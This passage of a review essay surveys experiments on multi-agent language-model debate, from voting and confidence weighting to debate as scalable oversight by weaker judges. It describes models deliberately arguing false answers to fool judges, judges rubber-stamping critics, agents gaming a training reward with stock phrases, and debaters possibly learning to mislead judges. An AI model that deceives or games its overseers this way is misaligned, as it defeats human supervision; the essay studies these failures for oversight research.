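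Debate can still help when a program can check only part of the task. A critic can look for an input that exposes a bug the tests may have missed. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one the user wanted. This may be why debate did so well in *From Soliloquy to Agora*, where software could solve the mathematical models that the agents wrote but couldn't check whether those models matched the written problems.

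Parmar and colleagues tested debate on a task of this kind, cleaning up tables of data. In one set of experiments, a model had to find incorrect cells, which a critic could compare with the rest of the table. Debate raised the F1 score of Claude 4 Sonnet from 0.19 to 0.47. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, rises when a model finds more errors and falls when it raises more false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to gain almost as much, but most of its answers without debate were in a format the scoring program couldn't read. With stricter formatting instructions, its gain from debate nearly disappeared.

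In other experiments, models had to write a series of operations to clean a table. Debate lowered the scores of all four models by 1.6 to 15.5 points, although none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The critic sometimes reported problems that did not exist, and the proposer removed correct operations in response.

The researchers then let the critic run code on the table and told the proposer to act only on objections that cited specific data. This version beat a single agent by 5.3 points. A single agent that used the same tools to check its own work did not improve, so the separate critic seems to have mattered. But the main measure in these experiments was the share of operations that referred to existing columns, which a short program could check without a debate.

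Retrieved sources could help in a similar way when no program can test the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that on 17–24% of their legal questions, every method failed, mostly because the answer required legal knowledge missing from the text the agents were given. Copies of one model are unlikely to supply that knowledge by arguing, but an agent that could look up another article might find it.

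The etiquette study suggests how much outside information can help, although the researchers supplied it rather than having the agents search for it. Adding the relevant social norm to the prompt raised the average accuracy of seven small models from 48.6% to 66.9%. Exchanging feedback then added about five points to the average debater's accuracy.

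## Whether agents should differ and how the group should decide

A second model can also supply knowledge that copies of one model lack. Developers train their models on different data and by different methods, so the models tend to have different gaps. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same architecture share failure modes. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions. At least one of them is right on 70% of questions if they fail on the same ones, and on 91% if their errors are independent. The second model could correct the first on the extra 21%. Real pairs fall between these two cases.

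### Mixing different models

*ReConcile*, published by Chen, Saha and Bansal in 2024, was an early system that used different models as agents. The models discuss a question in a round-table format, revise their answers and rate their confidence. The final vote is weighted by confidence, so one agent at 0.9 can outvote two at 0.4 each. Later studies tested the mix of models and the confidence weighting separately.

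Zhang and colleagues found that debate rarely beat a single agent, but they got better results from debates that mixed two models. Each time an agent answered, their program chose GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only (%) | Llama only (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
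| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

The researchers found that every mixed debate scored higher than the average of the two single-model debates. But someone who has both models could use the better one. Compared with debates using only GPT-4o-mini, mixing raised scores by at most 2.4 points, and with AgentVerse it lowered them by 1.7.

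With the original procedure, the team that mixed GPT-4o-mini and Llama beat both single-model teams on four of the nine benchmarks. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, it scored 70.1%, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 62.2% for Llama. On MATH it scored 71.1%, below GPT-4o-mini's 75.4%. Most of the improvement came from questions that only one of the two models could answer. When neither model could answer, the mixed team usually failed too.

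A single GPT-4o-mini agent that reasoned step by step averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed debate. The comparison is unfair because the agents in the mixed debates were not told to reason step by step, and adding that instruction improved those debates too. Still, the experiment shows only that mixing improves debate, and it doesn't establish that a mixed team should debate instead of voting.

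*Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested this with 80 teams of three small models. Each team debated for two exchanges, and the paper compared its score with that of a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models. The vote averaged 89.4% and the debate 88.4%, and debate won only 83 of the 320 comparisons. A team's accuracy depended on how good its members were rather than on how much they differed.

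A weak agent can lower a group's accuracy by more than its variety raises it. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time. The two weaker agents would each have to be right 75% of the time for the vote to match the best agent. Discussion doesn't necessarily fix this, since Wynn and colleagues found that a weaker agent can disrupt a stronger one.

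Mixing stronger and weaker models doesn't always reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues teamed one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. On average, the weaker models scored 41.3% alone and the stronger ones 62.3%, while the teams scored 66.4% or 68.8%, depending on which model spoke first. But those debates took twelve turns, and a vote among several answers from the stronger model might have done as well.

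Mixing models may be most useful when nobody knows which model is best for a task. Li and colleagues report two averages for the original procedure. Mixed teams scored 72.9% and 61.9%, about the same as the best single-model teams (72.9% and 62.6%) and above the worst (63.6% and 29.3%).

How much a team gains from debate is a poor guide to which team to choose. Among the teams with debate-trained agents in *Learning from Self-Debate*, one built on two different models gained the most, 5.0 points, but a team built on a single base model had the highest final accuracy, 56.9%.

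### Personas are not different models

An easier way to make agents differ is to give copies of one model different personas. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tried this with 50 unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each of 23 models, the researchers measured how far apart the personas were in the model's internal representations and picked the most varied team.

These teams did worse than agents with no persona, by 2.1 to 4.4 points where the difference was statistically significant. The personas themselves, rather than their variety, seem to hurt small models, because teams with three nearly identical personas did even worse, scoring 4.3 points below plain debate on school math and 7.3 points below it on commonsense questions. Greater variety among the personas also did not make the agents' first answers disagree more.

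Varying the temperature did not help either. Voting over answers sampled at a range of temperatures scored within half a point of voting over answers sampled at a single temperature. Zhu and colleagues found that raising Qwen2.5-7B's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 did not increase the number of distinct answers. The model often gave the same answer in different words, sometimes in Chinese or Korean.

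### Weighting answers by confidence

In the counting model by Choi and colleagues, an agent adds one count for every answer it reads, and its expected belief in the right answer stays the same. Zhu and colleagues change the size of the count. Each answer now adds its author's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's new belief in the right answer is

(Sp + Wq) / (S + W)

where S is the total of its counts before the exchange, p is its belief, W is the total confidence of the answers it reads, and q is the share of that confidence behind the right answer. The belief rises whenever q is larger than p.

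Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer, p, is 0.6. It then reads three right answers and two wrong ones. If it weights them equally, p stays at 0.6. If it weights them by confidence, and the right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.4, p rises to 0.66. If those confidences are swapped, p falls to 0.54.

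Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief never falls, and sometimes rises, if confident answers are more likely to be right than hesitant ones. This condition is weaker than good calibration, which would require answers given with 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time. If every agent always claims 90% confidence, the weights are equal and the belief stays at 0.6, so uniform overconfidence makes the signal useless but not harmful. The signal is harmful when agents are more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, as they may be with common misconceptions.

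Without training to match confidence to accuracy, a model's stated confidence is only a weak signal of whether its answer is right. Qwen2.5-7B gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 58% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 64%. Training that rewarded the models for matching their confidence to their accuracy raised both figures to about 75%. Agreement among repeated answers from the same model distinguished right from wrong better, at about 85%, but it requires generating several answers.

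The researchers then trained the models to use one another's confidence in debate. The next table shows their average results over six benchmarks, with five agents. "Varied start" means choosing five initial answers out of ten so that as many as possible differ. The control training rewarded correct final answers but not well-judged confidence.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
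| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Varied start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied start and control training | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start and confidence training | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Confidence training beat the vote by one to two and a half points, and the control suggests that practice at combining answers doesn't explain all of that gain. The researchers did not test debates among badly calibrated agents, so the harm in the example above is still a prediction. During training, the agents stopped responding to their peers and wrote only a final answer. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which an agent can write without weighing anyone's argument.

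The varied start helped surprisingly little. It raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five first answers was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But the agents did not reliably choose the right answer when it was available, and final accuracy was only about a point above the vote. On MMLU it was about two points below. The method also samples ten answers, so a vote among ten would be a fairer comparison.

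### Voting or consensus

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven ways of ending a debate. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with an expert persona, spoke in turn. Under the three consensus rules, the debate ended once more than half, more than two-thirds, or all of the agents agreed on a solution. Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the solutions, divided 25 points among them, or approved any number of them.

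Approval voting failed because the agents approved nearly everything, and 59% of the debates that used it ended without a decision. The averages below exclude approval voting. The single answer comes from one agent reasoning step by step.

| Task | Single answer | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
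| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, F1) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks, where it beat consensus by 13.2 points on average, and consensus for knowledge tasks, where it beat voting by 2.8. They suggest that voting preserves several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes agents check a fact repeatedly before accepting it.

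The evidence for using voting on reasoning tasks is weak. Two-thirds of voting's lead over consensus comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model failed to follow the prompt when it worked alone or under the consensus rules. Llama 3 70B did follow the prompt, and with it the large gain disappeared. Voting and consensus tied on StrategyQA. The remaining support comes from reading comprehension, where consensus still did better on questions that couldn't be answered from the passage.

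Consensus beats voting by a small margin on all three knowledge tasks, but the decision rule itself may not be the cause. Consensus debates lasted 1.4 rounds on average and voting debates 3.4, so agents in the consensus groups had fewer chances to abandon a correct answer.

On StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly as agents discussed for more rounds before voting, except at ten rounds, where it jumped. With the discussion fixed at three rounds, accuracy tended to rise slightly as the number of agents increased from one to ten.

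They also asked agents to challenge a group's final answer. The agents rejected irrelevant answers 99% of the time and wrong answers from another model 75% of the time. But they challenged less often when they could read the discussion, by 60% on StrategyQA, and their replacement answers were no better on average.

Changing how the debate began helped more. Agents that spoke in turn usually polished the first speaker's draft. Having every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3% on average. Accuracy under the voting rules rose by 7.4% when agents also stopped replying to each other and saw only the solutions from the previous round. That format is close to Du and colleagues' original procedure.

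### Who speaks first and whose answer comes last

Xu and colleagues measured the advantage of speaking first. They ran ten pairings of a stronger and a weaker model on four benchmarks, with the strong agent speaking either before or after two copies of the weak one. When the two sides would have given different answers alone and the group adopted one of those answers, the group chose the strong agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group was also more accurate when the strong agent spoke first.

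When a strong agent spoke last, telling it to be less agreeable recovered 1.6 points of accuracy, while telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. When the strong agent was made stubborn, also making the weak agents agreeable increased its influence but slightly reduced accuracy, so the weak agents must have been contributing something.

When agents revise simultaneously, they favor the answers that come last in the prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, ran debates with ten agents and one exchange on logic, geometry and math problems. Listing the correct answers last raised accuracy by up to 24.4 points. In a separate test, 40 answers supported one view, and about 20 opposing answers placed after them were enough to change half the replies. Wrong answers also gained influence when they were listed last.

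The two findings are compatible because the first speaker in a sequential debate influences what all the other agents write, while reordering finished answers only changes how much weight a reader gives each one.

Listing the correct answers last requires knowing which ones are correct, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues put the most common answer last instead. This gained 0 to 9.6 points across 27 combinations of model and task, and less than four points in 24 of them. Ordinary debate beat self-consistency in 14 of the 27 combinations, and the reordered debate beat it in 21. That is an unusually good result for debate, but each debate generated 20 answers per question, and a fair comparison would give self-consistency at least as many. The method also strengthens the majority, so it should reduce accuracy when the majority is wrong.

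### Debating only when a model is unsure

Yoa and colleagues save computation by skipping most debates. In their method, LASE, one agent, the leader, first answers alone. LASE then checks the probabilities the model gave to the words of its final answer. If every word was likely and had no close alternatives, LASE keeps the answer. Otherwise, a second agent criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a third agent offers hints, and a fourth can follow. The helpers are copies of the same model with different instructions.

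| Model and test | Single answer (%) | Vote among seven (%) | Debate (%) | LASE (%) | Tokens, vote | Tokens, LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 74.8 | 87.2 | 5,200 | 1,100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest MATH problems | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 7,400 | 1,800 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 2,600 | 400 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 7,300 | 1,800 |
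| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 11,700 | 2,600 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM-Symbolic | 94.4 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 2,400 | 500 |

LASE was about as accurate as the vote, or slightly better, and used less than a quarter of the tokens. The debates used 5,600 to 29,100 tokens per question. GPT-4.1-mini did better on the hardest problems than on the general set, so something besides difficulty probably affected the scores, perhaps the required answer format.

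The gain can only come from questions where the leader was unsure. For GPT-4.1-mini on MATH-500, these were about 23% of the questions. An overall gain of 1.2 points therefore means consulting the helpers raised accuracy on those questions by about five points.

The method depends on the model's confidence predicting whether its answer is right. On MATH-500, answers in which every word had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when at least one word fell below 0.5. About one in seven of the most confident answers was therefore wrong, and the method never sent those to a helper. Yoa and colleagues argue that forcing a debate would rarely fix them, because a confident model tends to keep its answer when criticized and its copies tend to make the same mistakes. A different model might not make those mistakes, so it may be worth using one to check confident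 answers.

### A short recipe

These results support a fairly simple procedure for questions with short answers:

- Test the available models separately on questions with known answers, and leave out any that are much weaker than the best. Don't use personas as a substitute for different models.
- Have each agent answer alone, and stop if they agree.
- If they disagree, run one exchange in which all agents revise at once, and shuffle the order in which each agent sees the others' answers.
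- Take a majority vote. Weight it by confidence only if right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones in the test.

If three agents disagree on 30% of questions, holding one round of debate only when they disagree takes an average of 3.9 generations per question, compared with six if they always debate.

On present evidence, one exchange between agents is enough. In ten mixed teams from *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fourth. If the answers to a sample of questions are known, the group could use Hu and colleagues' stopping rule to set a different debate length.

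None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, and the gains from its parts may not add up. Most used small or older models on multiple-choice and math questions. A larger vote among the same models, using the same number of tokens, is still the hardest baseline to beat, so it is a useful comparison for anyone adopting the procedure. When all the agents agree on a wrong answer, the procedure stops at once and returns it.

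## Whether debate helps a weaker judge reach the right verdict

When every agent in a peer debate gives the same wrong answer, no agent objects to it. In a judged debate, one agent must examine or oppose another's answer, so the judge may still hear what is wrong with it. This helps only if the judge, who knows less than the debaters, can tell a good objection from a bad one.

Researchers compare debate either with consultancy, where one model argues unopposed, or with a judge who gets no help. Debate has usually beaten consultancy, but its results against an unaided judge are more mixed, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

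### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two human debaters read a science fiction story of around 28,000 characters and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. In consultancy, a single expert argued for one of the answers, which had an even chance of being wrong.

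*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question but had language models do the arguing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the program kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies.

| Experts | Judges | No help (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
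|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | people | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | people | about 50 | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | people | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

When people filled every role, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04, so a gap this large would arise about 4% of the time if the methods were equally good). That calculation treats the 250 sessions as independent, although many shared a story or a judge.

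Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the session. A judge who answers "50%" and ends the session immediately scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. By this measure, judges did better on average than an immediate "50%" only when people debated people.

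Consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, fails when the expert lies well. People who argued alone for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had not got the decisive evidence out of the expert, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it. GPT-4 rarely fooled judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, so an opponent had few successful lies to expose.

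Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive experts made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. This supports the claim behind debate that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least when both sides can quote the evidence.

### How the setup can flatter debate

A judge who hasn't read the story starts near 50% accuracy and learns something new from every genuine quotation. Debate may therefore help mainly by finding the right passage, which is useful but different from helping a judge follow difficult reasoning.

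Khan and colleagues found that model judges became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could do both. On balance, the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. The researchers also concede that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge would have no way to find out.

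Hiding the text from the judge does resemble one real problem, since a supervisor may have to assess an answer that draws on a whole scientific literature, where someone has to find the few passages that matter. In the experiments between people, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. But when the text is short enough, the judge can read it all. In the experiments with model judges, one that saw the whole story was right 92.5% of the time.

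Consultancy is also at a disadvantage by design. The experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only 50% of the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer, that judge would be right as often as the consultant. Michael and colleagues deliberately chose the harsher version to represent a model that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. This version is a reasonable test of the worst case but a weak baseline for ordinary use.

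### Judges who can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included math, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters, and four models as judges.

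Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. The next table compares debate with the judge answering alone. It omits the image tasks, where the difference was not significant.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | debate no better | debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | debate better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
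| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | debate better | debate worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters no stronger than itself. The two judges in between are the best guide to whether debate would help with oversight, and they gained little or nothing from it. Even on the tasks where the article was normally hidden from the judge, every judge did best when allowed to read it.

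The researchers also looked at sessions in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer from the model as a right one. When an opponent argued against the model, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers and accepted slightly fewer of its right ones.

The size of that trade depends on how often the model is right. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time. If a judge accepted 95% of the answers such a model argued for, then out of 100 questions it would be right on about 81 but catch only one of the 16 mistakes. If, with an opponent present, the judge accepted 85% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, it would be right on about 79 and catch eight mistakes.

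Someone who only wants answers would do slightly better with consultancy in this example. But a developer who uses the verdicts to train the model should care more about the eight mistakes, because training rewards the model for every mistake the judge approves.

### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden text and the forced lies. The judge sees the whole task, the proposer defends its own answer, and the critic is free to agree. In each of the five pairs, a stronger model plays both debaters and a weaker model from the same family is the judge.

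They score the verdicts with a measure called macro-F1. For correct solutions, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were deserved, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for incorrect solutions is calculated the same way, using the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Accuracy is 74%, but F1 is 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.43.

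The team's follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), gives the scores for each format. "One critique" means the judge saw the solution and the critic's first assessment, with no further speeches.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
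| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programs | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs and made almost no difference for the other two, although the data can't rule out gains of three to five points there. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer's defense, which seems to have lowered the consultancy score. The researchers consider 7.3 more reliable, so their overall range is 7 to 16 points.

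A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 might favor debate simply because debate leads judges to divide their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also raised accuracy, by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points for the first three pairs and by 1.3 and 0.6 points for the others, so the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of score.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. When the larger Qwen pair's judge saw a critique as well as the solution, its approval rate fell by 35 percentage points for wrong solutions and stayed about the same for right ones. Opus 4.5 was different because it was too strict without a critique. Seeing one raised its approval rate by 33 points for right solutions, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

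These scores depend on an accurate answer key. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges approved 90% of failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced the increase to the benchmark and found flaws in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's approval was counted as an error.

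### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but in the two pairs where debate failed, the weaker judge could already check solutions about as well as the critic.

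The researchers tested this by giving the larger Qwen debaters a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. The consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the debate score stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge needed less help. Also using the simpler prompt reduced the advantage to 1.9 points, which was no longer significant.

The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Reviewers read the judges' responses and counted how often a judge that ruled correctly had worked something out for itself. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in 91–100% of debates. For the gpt-oss judge, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debates and 16% with a single critique. For Qwen3-4B, the shares were 67%, 53% and 25%, respectively.

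The evidence for the second condition is weaker. The reported rates cover only correct verdicts, so they can't show whether checking protects a judge from a mistaken critic. The follow-up post suggests that it often doesn't. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge, which supposedly checked much less, had 0.90 and 0.56. Critics tend to go wrong on harder questions, so each judge's two figures aren't strictly comparable, but Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges were probably mostly rubber-stamping.

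If so, debate helped because the judge copied a better-informed critic. In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could then use its verdict without a judge. The judge matters when the critic may be dishonest, which this experiment did not test. Another objection to the post was that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", since the critic has no reason to mislead anyone.

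Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so five pairs can't show whether both are necessary. The follow-up added three pairs on math problems, where debate significantly beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 both after a debate and when it saw only the solution, compared with 0.68 after consultancy, so debate only avoided the harm done by a persuasive consultant. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.69 after a debate and 0.64 when it saw only the solution.

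### People and models as judges

In most of these experiments the judge was a language model standing in for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports tests with both kinds of judge. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten scientific and technical developments, with no information hidden. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded exploratory research. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

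The 507 human judges took part in five separate experiments. In the main one, with about 90 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The different starting points complicate this comparison. People who started at 41% could have reached 50% by guessing the second time, since they had only two statements to choose from. The final scores after debate and consultancy differ by about nine points, with a combined standard error of nearly eight, so on their own they don't establish that debate was better.

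*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a larger experiment on claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Judges were more accurate after debate, whether they began with mainstream or skeptical views, but the benefit was larger for those with mainstream views. When these judges stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

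The model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had mixed results.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

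GPT-5.2's gain is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold and Claude Sonnet 4's loss is not, but both p-values are close to the threshold, so the evidence for each is about equally weak. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). The clearest result in the table is that the smallest judge's accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing.

Most of the models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little and might lead them to abandon a right answer. The people knew much less about the topics beforehand. This fits the earlier studies, in which debate helped most when it supplied something the judge lacked.

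Human judges did not become more accurate when they discussed a debate with each other after reading it. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A majority vote among judges scored 62.5%, barely above the 61.3% that individual judges averaged in the combined data, and a vote weighted by confidence scored 65.3%. Confidence also helped show which verdicts to trust, since 74% of judges who were at least 75% confident were right.

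### Letting the experts resolve their disagreement

A very weak judge may be unable to follow the arguments. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to relieve the judge of that task by having two expert models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each turn, either expert may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then decides. In the comparison debates, each expert had to defend its first answer throughout.

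The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In "separate advice", the judge read arguments that each expert had written without seeing the other's.

| Experts | Judge alone (%) | Better expert alone (%) | Separate advice (%) | Debate (%) | Resolution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
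| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and test. After a debate, these judges were right about as often as if they had chosen between the two experts at random. Resolution's advantage depended on a weak judge. When the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge for the first pair of experts, resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each test but trailed it by about three points with the two stronger judges.

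However, the judge hardly took part. The experts agreed by the end on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Resolution is therefore close to peer debate between two agents, with the judge confirming the result. As in peer debate, the expert that was right can give in, so that both present the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. On average, taking the better expert's first answer would have scored higher, although the second pair improved on its better member.

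The method also depends on the experts being honest. If one of them deliberately argued for a false answer, it would only have to persuade the other, and the judge would almost certainly accept it. So these results support using cooperation to get better answers from models that developers already trust, but they don't show that it can supervise untrusted ones.

### What structured judging needs

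In structured judging, the judge follows a fixed series of steps before ruling. The judge should first assess the answer alone and record a verdict, since arguments can make a judge less accurate. An independent critic then examines the answer and is free to agree with it. A critic who objects must point to something the judge can check, such as a passage, a failing input or a particular step in the answer. The judge checks it and explains any change from the first verdict.

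Developers also need to test the critic and the judge together on questions with known answers. The judge gains nothing unless the critic is more accurate than the judge's first verdict. The test should include some deliberately false critiques, because a judge who accepts those is only repeating the critic. If the judge can't check the critiques, more capable debaters won't solve the problem. Nobody has tested this whole procedure, and the evidence for each part comes from a few experiments.

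A single critique shows the judge where to look, which later speeches mostly don't do. In the successful pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, verdicts after one critique matched those after a full debate 94–99% of the time. Their full debate takes about seven generations, including the verdict, while a solution, a critique and a verdict take three. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic, to defend a separate solution, made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score from 0.69 to 0.64.

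Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues ran debates about stories for up to six rounds. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became clearly less accurate after that. Human judges also did no better when they could ask the debaters questions.

Longer debates could still be necessary when one critique leaves a dispute the judge can't settle. In the 1,024-step calculation described earlier, Alice and Bob needed ten exchanges to narrow their dispute to a step that the judge could work out by hand. None of the experiments in this section required that kind of narrowing, and none trained its debaters on the judge's verdicts. Such training might teach debaters to make better use of later rounds, or to mislead the judge in them.

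## Whether debate still works when models are trained to win it

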